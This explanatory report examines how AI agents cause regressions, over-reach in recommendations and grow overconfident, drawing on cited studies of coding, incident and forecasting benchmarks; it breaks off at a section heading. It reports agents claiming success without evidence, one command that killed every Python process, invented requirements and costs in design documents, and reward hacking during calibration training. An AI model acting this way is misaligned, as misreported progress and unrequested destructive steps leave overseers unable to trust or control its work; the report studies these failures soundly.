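OpenLibrary's patch failed to produce the intended result. A missed dependency can also cause a regression, in which a change breaks something that already worked. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends reporting these two outcomes separately, because a patch can pass the test for the bug it targets and still break a feature elsewhere.

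On *TensorBench* (2026), a set of tasks in software for numerical computing, 16.1% of the patches from Claude 4.7 broke at least one existing test, compared with 27.1% for Claude 4.6. The rate for OpenAI's Codex rose from 28.1% in version 5.3 to 36.7% in version 5.4, then fell to 23.6% in version 5.5. Each version of Codex completed more tasks than the one before, so a team that compared only success rates would have missed the increase in version 5.4.

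Regressions become more likely over a series of changes. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) uses 280 chains of 20 requests, built from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent starts each request in a new conversation but works on the code left by its earlier requests. Hidden tests then check the new behaviour and all earlier behaviour.

The share of attempts in which an agent broke a working test ranged from 22.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 42.8% for Kimi K3, with GPT-6 Astra at 35.1%. For nine of the ten models, the most common cause of failure was breaking behaviour that the request didn't concern, although AI models assigned the causes, so this breakdown is only a rough guide. Small risks add up, as they do with the motor's five dependencies. About 3% to 6% of requests failed at each step. At that rate, the chance of completing 20 requests without a failure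 roughly matches the share of attempts in which nothing went wrong, which ranged from 27.5% to 55.8%.

The broken test usually belonged to one of the agent's earlier requests. The agent had no memory of those requests and couldn't see their tests. Companies normally keep such tests with the code, where an agent can run them, so the rate may be lower in practice. But a lot of working behaviour in company software has no test.

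Agents could write the missing tests themselves, but Cuadron and Gupta found that agents' own tests barely reduced the chance of an unnoticed mistake. *SWE Atlas* (2026) suggests this is partly because agents mostly test what a function should do and rarely test what should stay unchanged. For example, GPT-5.4 wrote a test for a function that processes incoming mail, but the test checked only a case in which the function had nothing to do, so it still passed after the researchers replaced the whole function with a single line returning zero.

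### Giving the model a map

If models have trouble finding dependencies, a company can write the dependencies down for them. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) tested a simple version of this, a text file that lists which tests go with each code file. After making a change, the agent looks up the relevant tests, runs them and fixes any failures.

A small Qwen model attempting 100 bug fixes broke 6.08% of the existing tests without a map of which tests to check, and 1.82% with one. When it was told to write tests first but had no map, it broke 9.94%. Alonso and colleagues conclude that agents benefit more from knowing which tests to check than from being told how to work.

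Two of the 100 tasks account for 390 of the 407 fewer test failures with the map. In one, the agent broke all 322 tests without the map and 12 with it. In the other, it broke 80 tests without the map and submitted no patch with it. The share of submitted patches that broke at least one test rose from 30.2% without the map to 33.3% with it. The map may have prevented one very bad patch, but the experiment provides little evidence that it makes regressions less common.

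Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Causely*, tested a much richer map. Causely is a commercial product that tracks which services are running, how they depend on each other and which faults could explain the current symptoms. The researchers work for the company that makes it.

The experiment used a demonstration shop with 24 services. An introduced fault made the payment service reject every transaction, which also affected three other services. Four agent setups, based on Claude Code, Codex and HolmesGPT, each answered six questions about the faulty shop and three about the same shop when it was healthy. Each setup answered every question with and without Causely, making 72 runs in total. The table combines the answers for the faulty and healthy shops.

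| Question | Correct without Causely | Correct with Causely |
|---|---|---|
| What state is the system in? | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Which services or teams does the problem affect? | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| What is the root cause? | 9 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Is a restart safe? | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The rise in root cause accuracy that the company highlights, from 75% to 100%, is therefore a difference of three answers. Agents with Causely also answered questions about the fault 63% faster on average. Four of the seven wrong answers without Causely were about the healthy shop, where agents reported problems that didn't exist. Codex, for example, blamed old connection errors in the checkout log on a restart of the product catalogue 74 minutes earlier. The link between the two services was plausible, but nothing was wrong at the time.

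These results don't isolate the value of a dependency map. Causely has a function that returns the likely root cause, or reports that there is none, so an agent could just pass on its diagnosis. The test also covered only one fault, and the company reports no significance tests. The company never gave the agents a map with a deliberate error, so it is unknown whether they would have noticed one.

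Paipuru warns that an outdated dependency map may be worse than none, because an agent can confidently follow it to the wrong files. A program can rebuild a map of imports after every code change, and Causely updates its map from the live system. But a map based on observed traffic can omit the quarterly finance program from the earlier example, and neither method will find an agreement that two teams never wrote down. People have to add those links and remove them when they no longer apply.

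Even from an accurate map, a model mostly learns where to look. In the timeout example, a map of the services would show that shoppers' requests pass through the gateway, but probably not that the gateway cuts them off after 15 seconds. The model would still have to open the gateway's settings and do the multiplication.

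## When a recommendation goes beyond its evidence

A model can find every relevant file, read each one correctly, and still recommend something the files don't justify. In the timeout example, the gateway's settings show that 10 seconds is too long, but whether 4 seconds is safe also depends on whether the checkout service can cope with requests that stay open longer.

### Grades of support

To judge how strongly evidence supports a claim, compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

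support ratio = Pr(evidence | claim true) / Pr(evidence | claim false)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio far above 1 strongly supports the claim, a ratio of 1 means the evidence has no bearing on it, and a ratio near 0 counts heavily against it.

Suppose card payments in an online shop start to fail at 14:05, three minutes after engineers released a new version of the payment service. The table shows how strongly some possible pieces of evidence would support the claim that the release caused the failures.

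| Grade | Evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Establishes the claim | The same test payments fail on the new version every time and never on the old one | This would hardly ever happen if the release were innocent |
| Is only consistent with it | The failures began three minutes after the release | Something else may have gone wrong at about the same time |
| Contradicts it | The failures began ten minutes before the release | A cause can't come after its effect |
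| Has no bearing on it | The release notes have the right date | They would have it either way |

The less often the company releases new versions, the more strongly a fault soon after a release suggests that the release caused it. Suppose half of all faults caused by a release show up within five minutes. If the company releases once a week, an unrelated fault has only a 0.05% chance of starting in the five minutes after a release, so a fault caused by the release is about 1,000 times as likely to start in that window. If the company releases every half hour, an unrelated fault has about a 17% chance, and a fault caused by the release is only 3 times as likely to start then. A model can therefore quote the times of the release and the fault correctly and still be wrong about how strongly they suggest that the release was the cause.

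### From a diagnosis to an action

Suppose this company releases software every half hour. A model reports that the failures began three minutes after the release, that the release changed the payment code, and that this error had not occurred in the past month. It concludes that the release caused the failures and that going back to the previous version is safe and will restore payments, so it recommends doing that.

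All three facts are true, but together they make the diagnosis likely rather than certain. They have no bearing at all on whether going back is safe. Even a correct diagnosis would justify the action only with further premises:

- The action removes the cause or stops its effects.
- Its side effects are acceptable.
- No available alternative is clearly better.
- People can undo it in time if it goes wrong, or the evidence is strong enough to accept that they can't.

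Suppose the model is right that the release caused the failures, but the release also changed the format in which the database stores orders, and the previous version can't read the new format. The model's advice to go back to that version would still be bad. Going back would restore payments, but the shop would lose track of every order placed since the release. The failures all came from a new payment option, which an engineer could have switched off with one setting and switched on again seconds later.

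*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) describes a real case of this kind. Claude Code noticed duplicate Python processes while running an experiment. It reasonably decided to clear them and start again, but one of its commands stopped every Python process, including the agent itself.

### Causes and fixes for cloud incidents

In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested models' diagnoses and recommendations on the same incidents. They collected 950 incident reports published by Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, and removed the sentences that gave away the cause or the fix. Each model received an incident's title and a summary of the remaining text, and had to identify the cause and recommend a fix.

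In one incident, customers of Google Cloud and Google Workspace couldn't attach files to support requests for five and a half hours. A configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, caused the problem. Google's engineers disabled attachments and reversed the change. The model's output instead gave the cause as a likely problem with "the backend service, API, or database". Its description of the fix would fit almost any outage: engineers had identified the cause, restored the feature, informed users and reviewed the incident afterwards.

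The summary described only the symptom, so it was consistent with all of these causes and many others. The model would have done better to ask what had changed shortly before the outage. It hedged with "likely", but the real cause was not among its three suggestions.

The researchers graded the answers of three models (GPT-4.1 and two open models with 32 billion parameters) for 25 incidents from each company's service.

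| Grade | Causes | Fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99 | 97 |
| Wrong, with factual errors | 84 | 177 |
| Wrong, with faulty reasoning | 73 | 29 |
| Declined to answer | 16 | 6 |
| Wrong for another reason | 103 | 66 |
| Total | 375 | 375 |

Only 7 of the correct causes and 8 of the correct fixes matched the engineers' account precisely. Factual errors were about twice as common among the fixes as among the causes. Tran and colleagues suggest that summaries with little detail led the models to propose unrelated steps.

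These figures are weak evidence of how well models diagnose incidents when they can read telemetry, but better evidence of what they do without it. The models declined to name a cause in only 4% of cases and a fix in under 2%, even though the researchers had removed the answers. The grading counted declining as incorrect. All three models are well behind the current frontier, so newer ones may decline more often.

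Automatic scoring would have missed many of these errors. Published explanations often have the form "A due to B", where A is the symptom and B the cause. A model can copy A from the summary, invent B, and still score well on measures that compare its wording with that of the engineers. The attachment answer scored highly for this reason.

### An invented storage rule

In the attachment case, the model's guess was at least plausible, but Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) saw an agent act on a rule that no record contained. For *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, they built a fictional company in Odoo, a program that businesses use to manage stock, orders and staff, and gave agents tasks with rules to follow. A separate program compared the company's database with the correct result. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 80% on ten easy tasks, but performance broke down as the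 researchers added constraints.

One task was to scrap LED boards with condensation damage. The agent assumed that water-damaged boards were kept in a fridge, searched for a storage location with that name, and found nothing. It concluded that somebody had already thrown the boards away, but they were in the warehouse with all the others.

The empty search result didn't show what had happened to the boards, because the company had no fridge and the search would have found nothing whether they were in the warehouse or in a skip. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. The paper's system was asked how much money a company had raised in December 2018, and replied that it had raised none, although the retrieved documents didn't mention the subject.

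Ivanov and colleagues write that the agent "almost always reported success", whether its solution was right or wrong, but they give no rate. They attribute this to the feedback it received, because faulty code produces an error message but a poor business decision usually doesn't. For example, under one rule the agent could buy only from American vendors. Its code searched for vendor names containing words such as "American" or "Northern" and ignored the field that gives each vendor's country. The code ran without errors, which was good evidence that it worked as a program but almost no evidence that it followed the rule.

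The researchers also suggest that training on code has taught agents to treat code that runs as a success. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it.

### Predictions without checks

ResearchGym gave agents the code and data from five machine-learning papers, but not the methods those papers proposed, and asked the agents to improve on existing methods. An agent using GPT-5 did so in only one of 15 runs, though in that run it also beat the original researchers' result.

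In another run, Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the agent a description of the idea behind one paper's method. The agent had to build a generator of extra training data for a learning program. After one change it wrote "Returns should improve substantially", but the scores were near zero. It later called its work "in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the existing method's was 3,395. The agent made these statements after changing code or starting new jobs, without first running a basic check or a comparison with the existing method.

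According to the logs, the store for generated data was empty at every checkpoint. The generator had never produced anything, and the agent could have discovered this by checking one number. The quotations all come from this run, but the researchers report subtler forms of the same behaviour in many others.

Agents also drew opposite conclusions from logs that showed no new output. In one run, Claude Code checked a training log at least six times over about eight hours. It noticed that the log had stopped changing at 12:57, but decided that the output was probably waiting in memory and that training was continuing. Training had actually crashed. In another run, a GPT-5 agent took empty logs as proof that three jobs had failed, and cancelled them after 52 minutes.

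A log can stop updating because training crashed or because writing to the file was delayed, so neither agent had enough evidence for its conclusion. A recently saved copy of the model, for instance, would have been much better evidence that training was still making progress.

### Unsupported numbers in design documents

The same problem appears before anyone has built the system. Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Trust at Your Own Peril*, compared documents written by language models with documents that experts had written for an imaginary military ground robot. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude received a description of the robot and 52 requests for short passages. A text-comparison program rated Claude's passages closest to the experts' writing, so the researchers examined those in detail and found three types of failure.

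The first problem was that Claude set requirements too early. One request was for the robot's environmental attributes, in a document meant to describe needs and leave detailed requirements for later. The experts wrote that the robot must comply with environmental laws and treaties, while Claude wrote that it must work from −20 to +60 °C and in sandstorms, without citing any standard or analysis. If engineers accepted this list, they might overlook conditions it left out.

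The second was giving estimates with no basis. The table compares two of Claude's cost limits with the experts'.

| Cost limit | Experts | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| One robot | $0.6 million | $383 million |
| Buying and running the whole fleet | $3,500 million | $25 million |

Claude set a limit for one robot that was about 640 times the experts' figure and 15 times its own limit for the whole fleet. The third type of failure was adding requirements nobody had asked for, such as a minimum number of hours of operation without resupply.

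The prompts were partly to blame. They called for specific limits and an answer written as an engineer with over 30 years of experience, but included no cost data. Even the experts' figures couldn't have been worked out from the prompt, but a careful engineer would have pointed out that information was missing. The comparison covers a single case and models that are now obsolete, so it is better evidence of what such errors look like than of how common they are today.

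### Why engineers accept such advice

Claude's cost statement looked professional because it distinguished a minimum acceptable figure from a target and gave the financial year for its prices, as an expert would. This polish is easy to produce. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, all three models scored almost 0 until the researchers added a length limit to each request. The scores then rose to between 0.91 and 0.99, and the highest-scoring set contained the $383 million robot.

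Citations can also make advice seem more credible. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot questions of their own choice and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. Some of those who saw citations were given links taken at random from other people's questions.

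People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. In the reported results, even random citations raised trust, though less than valid ones. A citation counted as valid if a web search for the finished answer had returned the page. Nobody checked whether the page supported the answer, so even a valid citation was stronger evidence that the page covered the same subject than that it supported the answer.

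People checked citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and a check meant only moving the mouse over a number to see the web address. People who checked gave lower ratings, but that doesn't show that checking lowered their trust, since people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it. Answers with random citations averaged 7.55 when people checked them, and answers without citations averaged 7.73, a difference that was not statistically significant. This fits the idea that a bad citation stops raising trust once someone looks at it, but people's existing doubts could also explain the result.

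The participants were members of the public with little at stake if they were wrong. Engineers who know their own company's documents may be harder to convince. But they have less time to check during an outage, and a link to an internal wiki looks much the same whether the page answers the question or only mentions it.

### When incomplete evidence is enough

Engineers often act on incomplete evidence. In an outage, waiting for proof can do more harm than trying a fix that turns out to be wrong, so it would be unreasonable to demand that a model's advice always rest on a confirmed diagnosis.

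CloudIR-Bench even offers some evidence that a fix can be right when the diagnosis isn't. GPT-4.1 gave 49 correct fixes but only 34 correct causes for the same incidents, so at least 15 of the correct fixes came with a wrong or missing diagnosis. Reversing the latest change, for example, can work even if nobody yet knows what was wrong with it. (Most of these fixes lacked important details, however, and Tran and colleagues did not test engineers on the same summaries.)

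Whether a guess is good enough depends on what happens if it is wrong. Let p be the probability that the diagnosis is right, G the net gain from acting if it is, and L the net loss if it isn't. Acting is better than doing nothing when:

p × G > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently p > L / (G + L)

In the payment example, suppose stopping the failures is worth $20,000. Switching off the new payment option costs $1,000 if the diagnosis is wrong and almost nothing if it is right. Going back to the previous version makes $15,000 worth of orders unreadable whether or not the diagnosis is right.

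| | Switch off the option | Go back to the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the diagnosis is right | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Loss if it is wrong | $1,000 | $15,000 |
| Probability needed to justify acting | 5% | 75% |
| Expected result at 60% | +$11,600 | −$3,000 |

At 60% confidence in the diagnosis, the same evidence justifies switching off the option but not rolling back to the earlier version, and switching it off remains the better choice even if the diagnosis is certain. An engineer could also spend five minutes sending test payments to both versions, which makes sense if the delay does less harm than the mistakes it is likely to prevent.

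The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of L. A model that never saw the change to the database would assume that going back would be easy, and would recommend the change even on weak evidence. So acting on a guess is most reasonable when people understand the side effects, can reverse the action quickly, and have decided in advance what result would show that they were wrong. The model should also say that it is guessing. The ResearchGym agent had good reason to try its idea, but it said the idea was working without enough evidence for that claim.

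### Checking advice claim by claim

A natural defence is to split an answer into separate claims and compare each one with its source. An engineer or a second model grades the support for each claim, and can then calculate an overall score:

supported share = claims that a source establishes / all claims in the answer

Leung and colleagues recommend checking answers after they are written as a remedy for made-up content. These checks would catch many of the errors above, since no record mentions a fridge and no source gives a price of $383 million or a range of −20 to +60 °C.

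The check doesn't test whether a source is true, so advice copied accurately from an outdated wiki page would pass. An answer to the wrong question can also pass. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, a user asked for the facts of a woman's crime, and the model gave her conviction and sentence. Both were correct, but the answer left out that she had tampered with the brakes of her business partner's car. Graders can also make mistakes, especially by treating evidence that is only consistent with a claim as proof of it.

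For recommendations, the most serious gap in the supported share is that it doesn't count claims the advice relies on but leaves unstated. The payment advice contained three established facts and three claims that went beyond them: that the release caused the failures, that rolling it back was safe, and that rolling it back would restore payments. Its supported share was therefore 50%. If the model deletes those three claims but keeps the facts and the instruction to roll back, the share rises to 100%, although the advice is just as dangerous.

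An instruction is neither true nor false, so checking an answer's stated claims does not test what it recommends. The checker also has to identify what the recommendation assumes about effects, side effects, alternatives and reversibility, and look for evidence for each assumption, even if the answer never mentions it. For the payment advice, the checker would open the database change to find out whether the previous version can read the new orders.

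## Why confidence can rise with access to information

A model that has read a lot about a system may be more confident in its advice than one that has read little, even when the extra reading hasn't improved the advice. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people.

### Clinicians and a case file

In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp asked eight clinical psychologists and 24 psychology students to read a real man's life story in four parts. After each part, they answered the same 25 questions about his habits and attitudes. Each question had five options, so guessing would get 20% right.

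| What the judges had read | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A few basic facts | 26.0% | 33.2% |
| Also his childhood | 23.0% | 39.2% |
| Also his school and college years | 28.4% | 46.0% |
| Also his army service and later life | 27.8% | 52.8% |

Confidence rose by almost 20 points, while accuracy stayed near the guessing rate and did not change significantly. The judges also changed fewer answers after each new part, which suggests that they made up their minds early and fitted the rest of the story to that view.

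Oskamp used only one case, and the story never stated the answers. His result therefore applies to material that is on the right subject but does not answer the question. A file that contained the answers would presumably have raised accuracy as well.

A rise in confidence is not a mistake in itself. Suppose an engineer knows that one of two services has failed and has no idea which, so 50% confidence in either is correct. The engineer then reads a log that points to the faulty service 80% of the time. Confidence should rise to 80%, because accuracy will too. The useful comparison is between the two rises:

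unjustified rise = change in mean confidence − change in accuracy

The engineer's confidence and accuracy both rise by 30 points, a difference of 0. From the first part to the last, the confidence of Oskamp's judges rose by 19.6 points and their accuracy by 1.8, a difference of 17.8 points.

### Search results that don't settle the question

A model might behave like Oskamp's judges partly because a search nearly always returns something. Xuan and colleagues tested this with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, which answered questions first from memory, then with a tool and instructions for using it, and finally with the tool after reinforcement learning. In this training, a model practises a task and receives rewards for good results.

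For factual questions, the tool was search, and for mathematics it was a program that runs code. To compare confidence fairly, the researchers looked only at questions the model got wrong under all three conditions. The table includes two of the five question sets, NQ and AIME. NQ consists of questions people typed into Google, and AIME is a mathematics competition for school students.

| | From memory | With the tool | With the tool and training |
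|---|---|---|---|
| NQ with search: accuracy | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% |
| NQ with search: confidence when wrong | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| AIME 2024 with code: accuracy | 12.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% |
| AIME 2024 with code: confidence when wrong | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |

The other three sets showed the same pattern. Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident, although its confidence in them was still very high at 86.8%.

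Xuan and colleagues call search an evidence tool, because it returns information without showing whether the answer built on it is right, and running code a verification tool, because the result can show that an answer is wrong. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search for something the documents don't cover still returns results. The researchers suggest that the model treats having searched as a sign of diligence and mistakes passages that share words with the question for support. A model might make the second mistake with the old wiki page in the checkout example.

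This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate it. The experiment always paired search with factual questions and code with mathematics, so the type of question could explain some of the difference. Using code without training also made the model worse at mathematics, and its confidence may have dropped because its programs kept failing. A better test would offer both tools for the same questions, such as whether a setting exists, which a model could look up in a manual or check by running a command.

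Search probably reduced the model's false confidence overall. After training, its expected calibration error (ECE) on NQ was 0.528, so its average confidence can't have exceeded its accuracy by more than 53 points. Xuan and colleagues don't report average confidence without search, but if it was near the 88% the model stated on its wrong answers, the gap was about 72 points. Accuracy rose much more than confidence. The model got about 57 of every 100 questions wrong with search, compared with 85 without it, but its confidence was a less useful warning of the remaining mistakes.

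### Training a model to report its confidence

Xuan and colleagues also tried to correct the model's confidence through training. Ordinary training rewards only correct answers, so a model has nothing to gain from admitting doubt. One alternative subtracts a penalty for misplaced confidence:

reward = y − λ(q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the model has a chance p of being right and honestly states it, then:

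expected reward = p − λp(1 − p)

With λ = 1 this is p², so effort on hard questions earns little reward. If a more careful search raises the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 30%, the expected reward rises by 0.20 under ordinary training but by only 0.08 with λ = 1. A wrong answer given with zero confidence also receives no penalty.

This reward cut the small model's ECE on NQ from 0.528 to 0.091, but accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. The researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. A company is unlikely to want an assistant whose confidence is well calibrated but whose answers are wrong more than three times as often as they are right.

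Their second design keeps the two outcomes apart, so that every right answer earns at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0:

right answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)

wrong answer: −β₂q²

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how much confidence matters. This version had an accuracy of 45.5% and an ECE of 0.303. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.600 to 0.699. Two other models, of 4 and 7 billion parameters, also became better calibrated with little or no loss of accuracy. But an ECE of 0.303 is still poor, and the researchers compared their method only with a weak form of statistical rescaling, which used a fixed setting rather than one fitted to the model's record. The gain in AUROC is the better argument for training, because that kind of rescaling doesn't change the order of the answers.

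### Extra text and self-checking

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and use part of it to check their work. Extra text in the context can shorten this reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models the same problems alone, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, just after the model had answered an unrelated problem in the same conversation, and alongside a separate problem in the same request.

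Across two sets of problems, reasoning became shorter in 29 of the 30 comparisons. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest reduction, 74%, on graduate-level science questions that followed an unrelated question. Its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%, so most of the missing reasoning had apparently been unnecessary. On the same science questions, gpt-oss-120b reasoned about 66% less after the Shakespeare text, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%.

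Results on programming problems were also mixed. Two models lost only one or two points with the added plays, but each lost six after an unrelated problem. Among 30 olympiad mathematics problems examined more closely, the losses were mainly on the medium and hard ones.

The models seem to have cut checking more than problem-solving. With the plays in its context, Qwen3-32B used 12% fewer tokens to reach its first possible answer, but its reasoning after that answer shrank by 36%.

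To test this more directly, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning, deleted the last 64 tokens, and had Qwen3-32B continue from there. Only the text before the problem varied. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of samples with no extra text, and in 46% with 16,000 irrelevant tokens. Words that often introduce reconsideration, such as "wait" and "alternatively", also became less common with the irrelevant text.

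This effect varied between models. Gemma 4 31B stopped about equally often with and without the plays, but much more often after an unrelated conversation.

Qwen3-32B also became more confident in the same unfinished reasoning. It chose the highest label, "almost certain", for 62.0% of the samples without the plays and 90.4% with them. When it gave a number instead, the share of samples with the top score of 99 rose only from 85.9% to 90.4%, and most of the other scores were 98. The plays gave the model no new evidence about the mathematics, so even this tiny numerical rise was unjustified.

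Asking for more care helped only partly. Gemma 4 31B solved 72.7% of olympiad problems without the plays and 67.0% with them. Adding an instruction to check everything again at the end of its reasoning raised accuracy to 68.3%, and also removing the plays at that point raised it to 71.8%. Training a small model on examples with irrelevant text restored most of the length of its reasoning but not all of its accuracy, which suggests that longer checking is not always better.

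Unlike Shakespeare's plays, engineering records usually include something relevant to the question. Replacing the plays with mathematical results led to similar losses, but those results weren't chosen to help with each problem. A log that contains the deciding evidence could easily be worth including even if the model checks its work somewhat less. The experiment is a stronger argument against attaching a whole ticket history to every request, whether or not the request needs it.

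### Reviewing a finished patch

Finished work can reassure a reviewer because it looks coherent. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on their 100 coding tasks by asking three reviewers for estimates under different conditions. The first saw the task and the project's code before any agent had attempted a solution. The second also saw the finished patch, and the third saw the patch and had instructions to look for bugs. Each reviewer used the same model as the agent that wrote the patch, and none could run the tests.

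| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate before the patch | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate with the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate when looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the patch | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC with the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC when looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

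All three models were slightly worse at telling good patches from bad ones when they could see the patch. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that seeing the patch gave the models no clear advantage. That is still surprising, because the patch is the most direct evidence of whether the agent succeeded.

The averages give little support to the idea that a patch makes reviewers more confident. Only GPT's mean estimate rose, and only slightly, while Gemini's started with no room to rise and fell by over 20 points. Most of the support comes from individual cases. One task was to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the patch existed, a reviewer gave a 45% chance of success and pointed out that the agent might not know the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software underlying the browser. The reviewer who saw the patch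 found its logic sound and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

Asking several models wouldn't necessarily have helped. Before any patch existed, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A preference for their own work doesn't explain the models' overconfidence either. On a smaller set of 25 tasks, Gemini's average confidence was 72% in its own patches and 91% in GPT's.

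The bug-hunting prompt told reviewers to find edge cases, failure modes and gaps before giving an estimate. Among patches that failed, the share given an estimate of at least 70% dropped from 72% to 45%. The review cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

The earlier comparison of working and broken changes showed that this only lowered GPT's estimates uniformly. One possible reason is that a reviewer told to find problems will find some in almost any patch. If it can't tell fatal problems from harmless ones, it will lower every estimate by about the same amount. Calibration still improves because the original estimates were far too high.

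The same shift would make estimates less accurate where most patches work. If 80% of patches had succeeded, lowering GPT's average estimate from 73% to 61% would have widened its gap from the success rate from 7 points to 19. A team should therefore check that bug-hunting lowers estimates more for bad patches than for good ones, as it may have done for Claude and Gemini.

### When access lowers confidence or improves it

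More information sometimes makes a model less confident. Kaddour and colleagues also had reviewers follow an agent's work in progress. Claude's mean estimate of the chance of success was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% halfway through and 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate of 27%. GPT's fell from 67% to 47%.

This growing doubt was no more useful than the earlier confidence, because estimates fell by similar amounts whether or not the agent went on to succeed. Claude's fell slightly more on the successful tasks. The prompt may have encouraged doubt by asking about signs of confusion, and unfinished work naturally looks incomplete. A team that stopped Claude whenever its confidence dropped would have ended many tasks that it was going to complete successfully.

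Good evidence can also leave a model underconfident. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested small models, most with about 7 billion parameters, on factual questions. It measured confidence by how closely 16 repeated answers agreed. In one condition, the model received ten passages that resembled the question but didn't answer it. In another, one of the ten passages contained the answer.

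The models were usually right and tended to be underconfident when given the one good passage, but they were strongly overconfident in the answers they gave when given only near misses. On English questions, the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.127 with no passages, 0.192 with ten near misses and 0.026 with the good passage. This supports the idea that confidence becomes unreliable because search finds related material without an answer, rather than because of search itself.

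As well as making the models overconfident in some answers, the near misses made them overly cautious and more likely to refuse. Qwen2.5-7B refused 35.5% of the questions it should have been able to answer from memory, compared with none when it had no passages.

The result also depends on how confidence is measured. When the models stated their confidence in words or numbers, one version of the question gave the opposite pattern, with a Brier score of 0.445 with no passages and 0.139 with the near misses. These scores exclude refusals, so part of the improvement may have come from the models declining the questions they would have done worst on.

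Larger models gained from search in a forecasting experiment. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, estimate the chances of 150 events on a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes such as elections and economic figures. Each model made forecasts at five points before the result, with and without web search. The researchers scored them against the market's own prices:

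skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

Search raised the overall skill of all ten models, though it lowered skill in six of the 50 combinations of model and time. Its effect varied more by subject. Search helped every model with economics and sports but made seven of the ten worse at politics. GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market on politics without search, with a skill of −0.005, but dropped to −0.484 with search.

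Lee and colleagues give no margins of error, and each subject had only 30 markets, so the results for single models could easily be due to chance. The Brier score also combines calibration with discrimination, so search may have improved the forecasts without making the models better calibrated. Still, search would be unlikely to improve all ten models' scores if it mainly inflated confidence. In Lacombe and colleagues' climate experiment, search likewise made models less likely to overrate scientists' confidence.

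The researchers suggest that public web pages contain more of the deciding information in some fields than in others. For instance, published economic data may settle a question about inflation, while political commentary often leaves a question about an election unanswered. If so, searching current metrics should be safer than searching old design discussions, even when both return plenty of results.

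### Confidence from internal states

Since stated confidence can change with irrelevant text, it may help to measure confidence without asking the model. Mammen and colleagues did this by recording a coding agent's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the end of each action. They averaged these lists over each task, compressed the result to 64 numbers, and used tasks with known outcomes to fit a simple statistical model that predicted success from those numbers. A second method measured how much the internal state changed from one step to the next.

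For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters working at a command line, the first method had an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.627 for a measure based on word probabilities. The researchers did not compare either method with stated confidence or vary the amount of irrelevant text. Extra text also changes a model's internal states, so a predictor fitted on short tasks could fail when the same agent reads thousands of log lines.

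### Newer models and harder tasks

Calibration results for models from mid-2026 are mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol was well calibrated on Sánchez's chart-reading quiz, but ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was badly overconfident on Khaitan and colleagues' geometry problems. The quiz was easy for these models and the geometry was extremely hard, so the contrast is weak evidence about whether newer models are better calibrated in general.

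Difficulty may also explain part of the overconfidence in the older experiments, since Kaddour and colleagues' agents failed most of their tasks and Xuan and colleagues' model got most of its questions wrong. But it can't alone explain why confidence rose in Oskamp's study, or why Qwen3-32B became more certain of the same reasoning, because in both cases the questions stayed the same and only the amount of reading changed.

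## How to test a model for these failures

An engineering team can test a model on its own past questions, because the team already knows how they turned out. A manageable test uses 40 questions and asks the model each one five times, with different material in the context each time. Any change in the answers to a question then comes from the material or from chance variation between runs. Setiawan's comparison of supportive, missing and misleading passages worked the same way.

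### Choosing the questions

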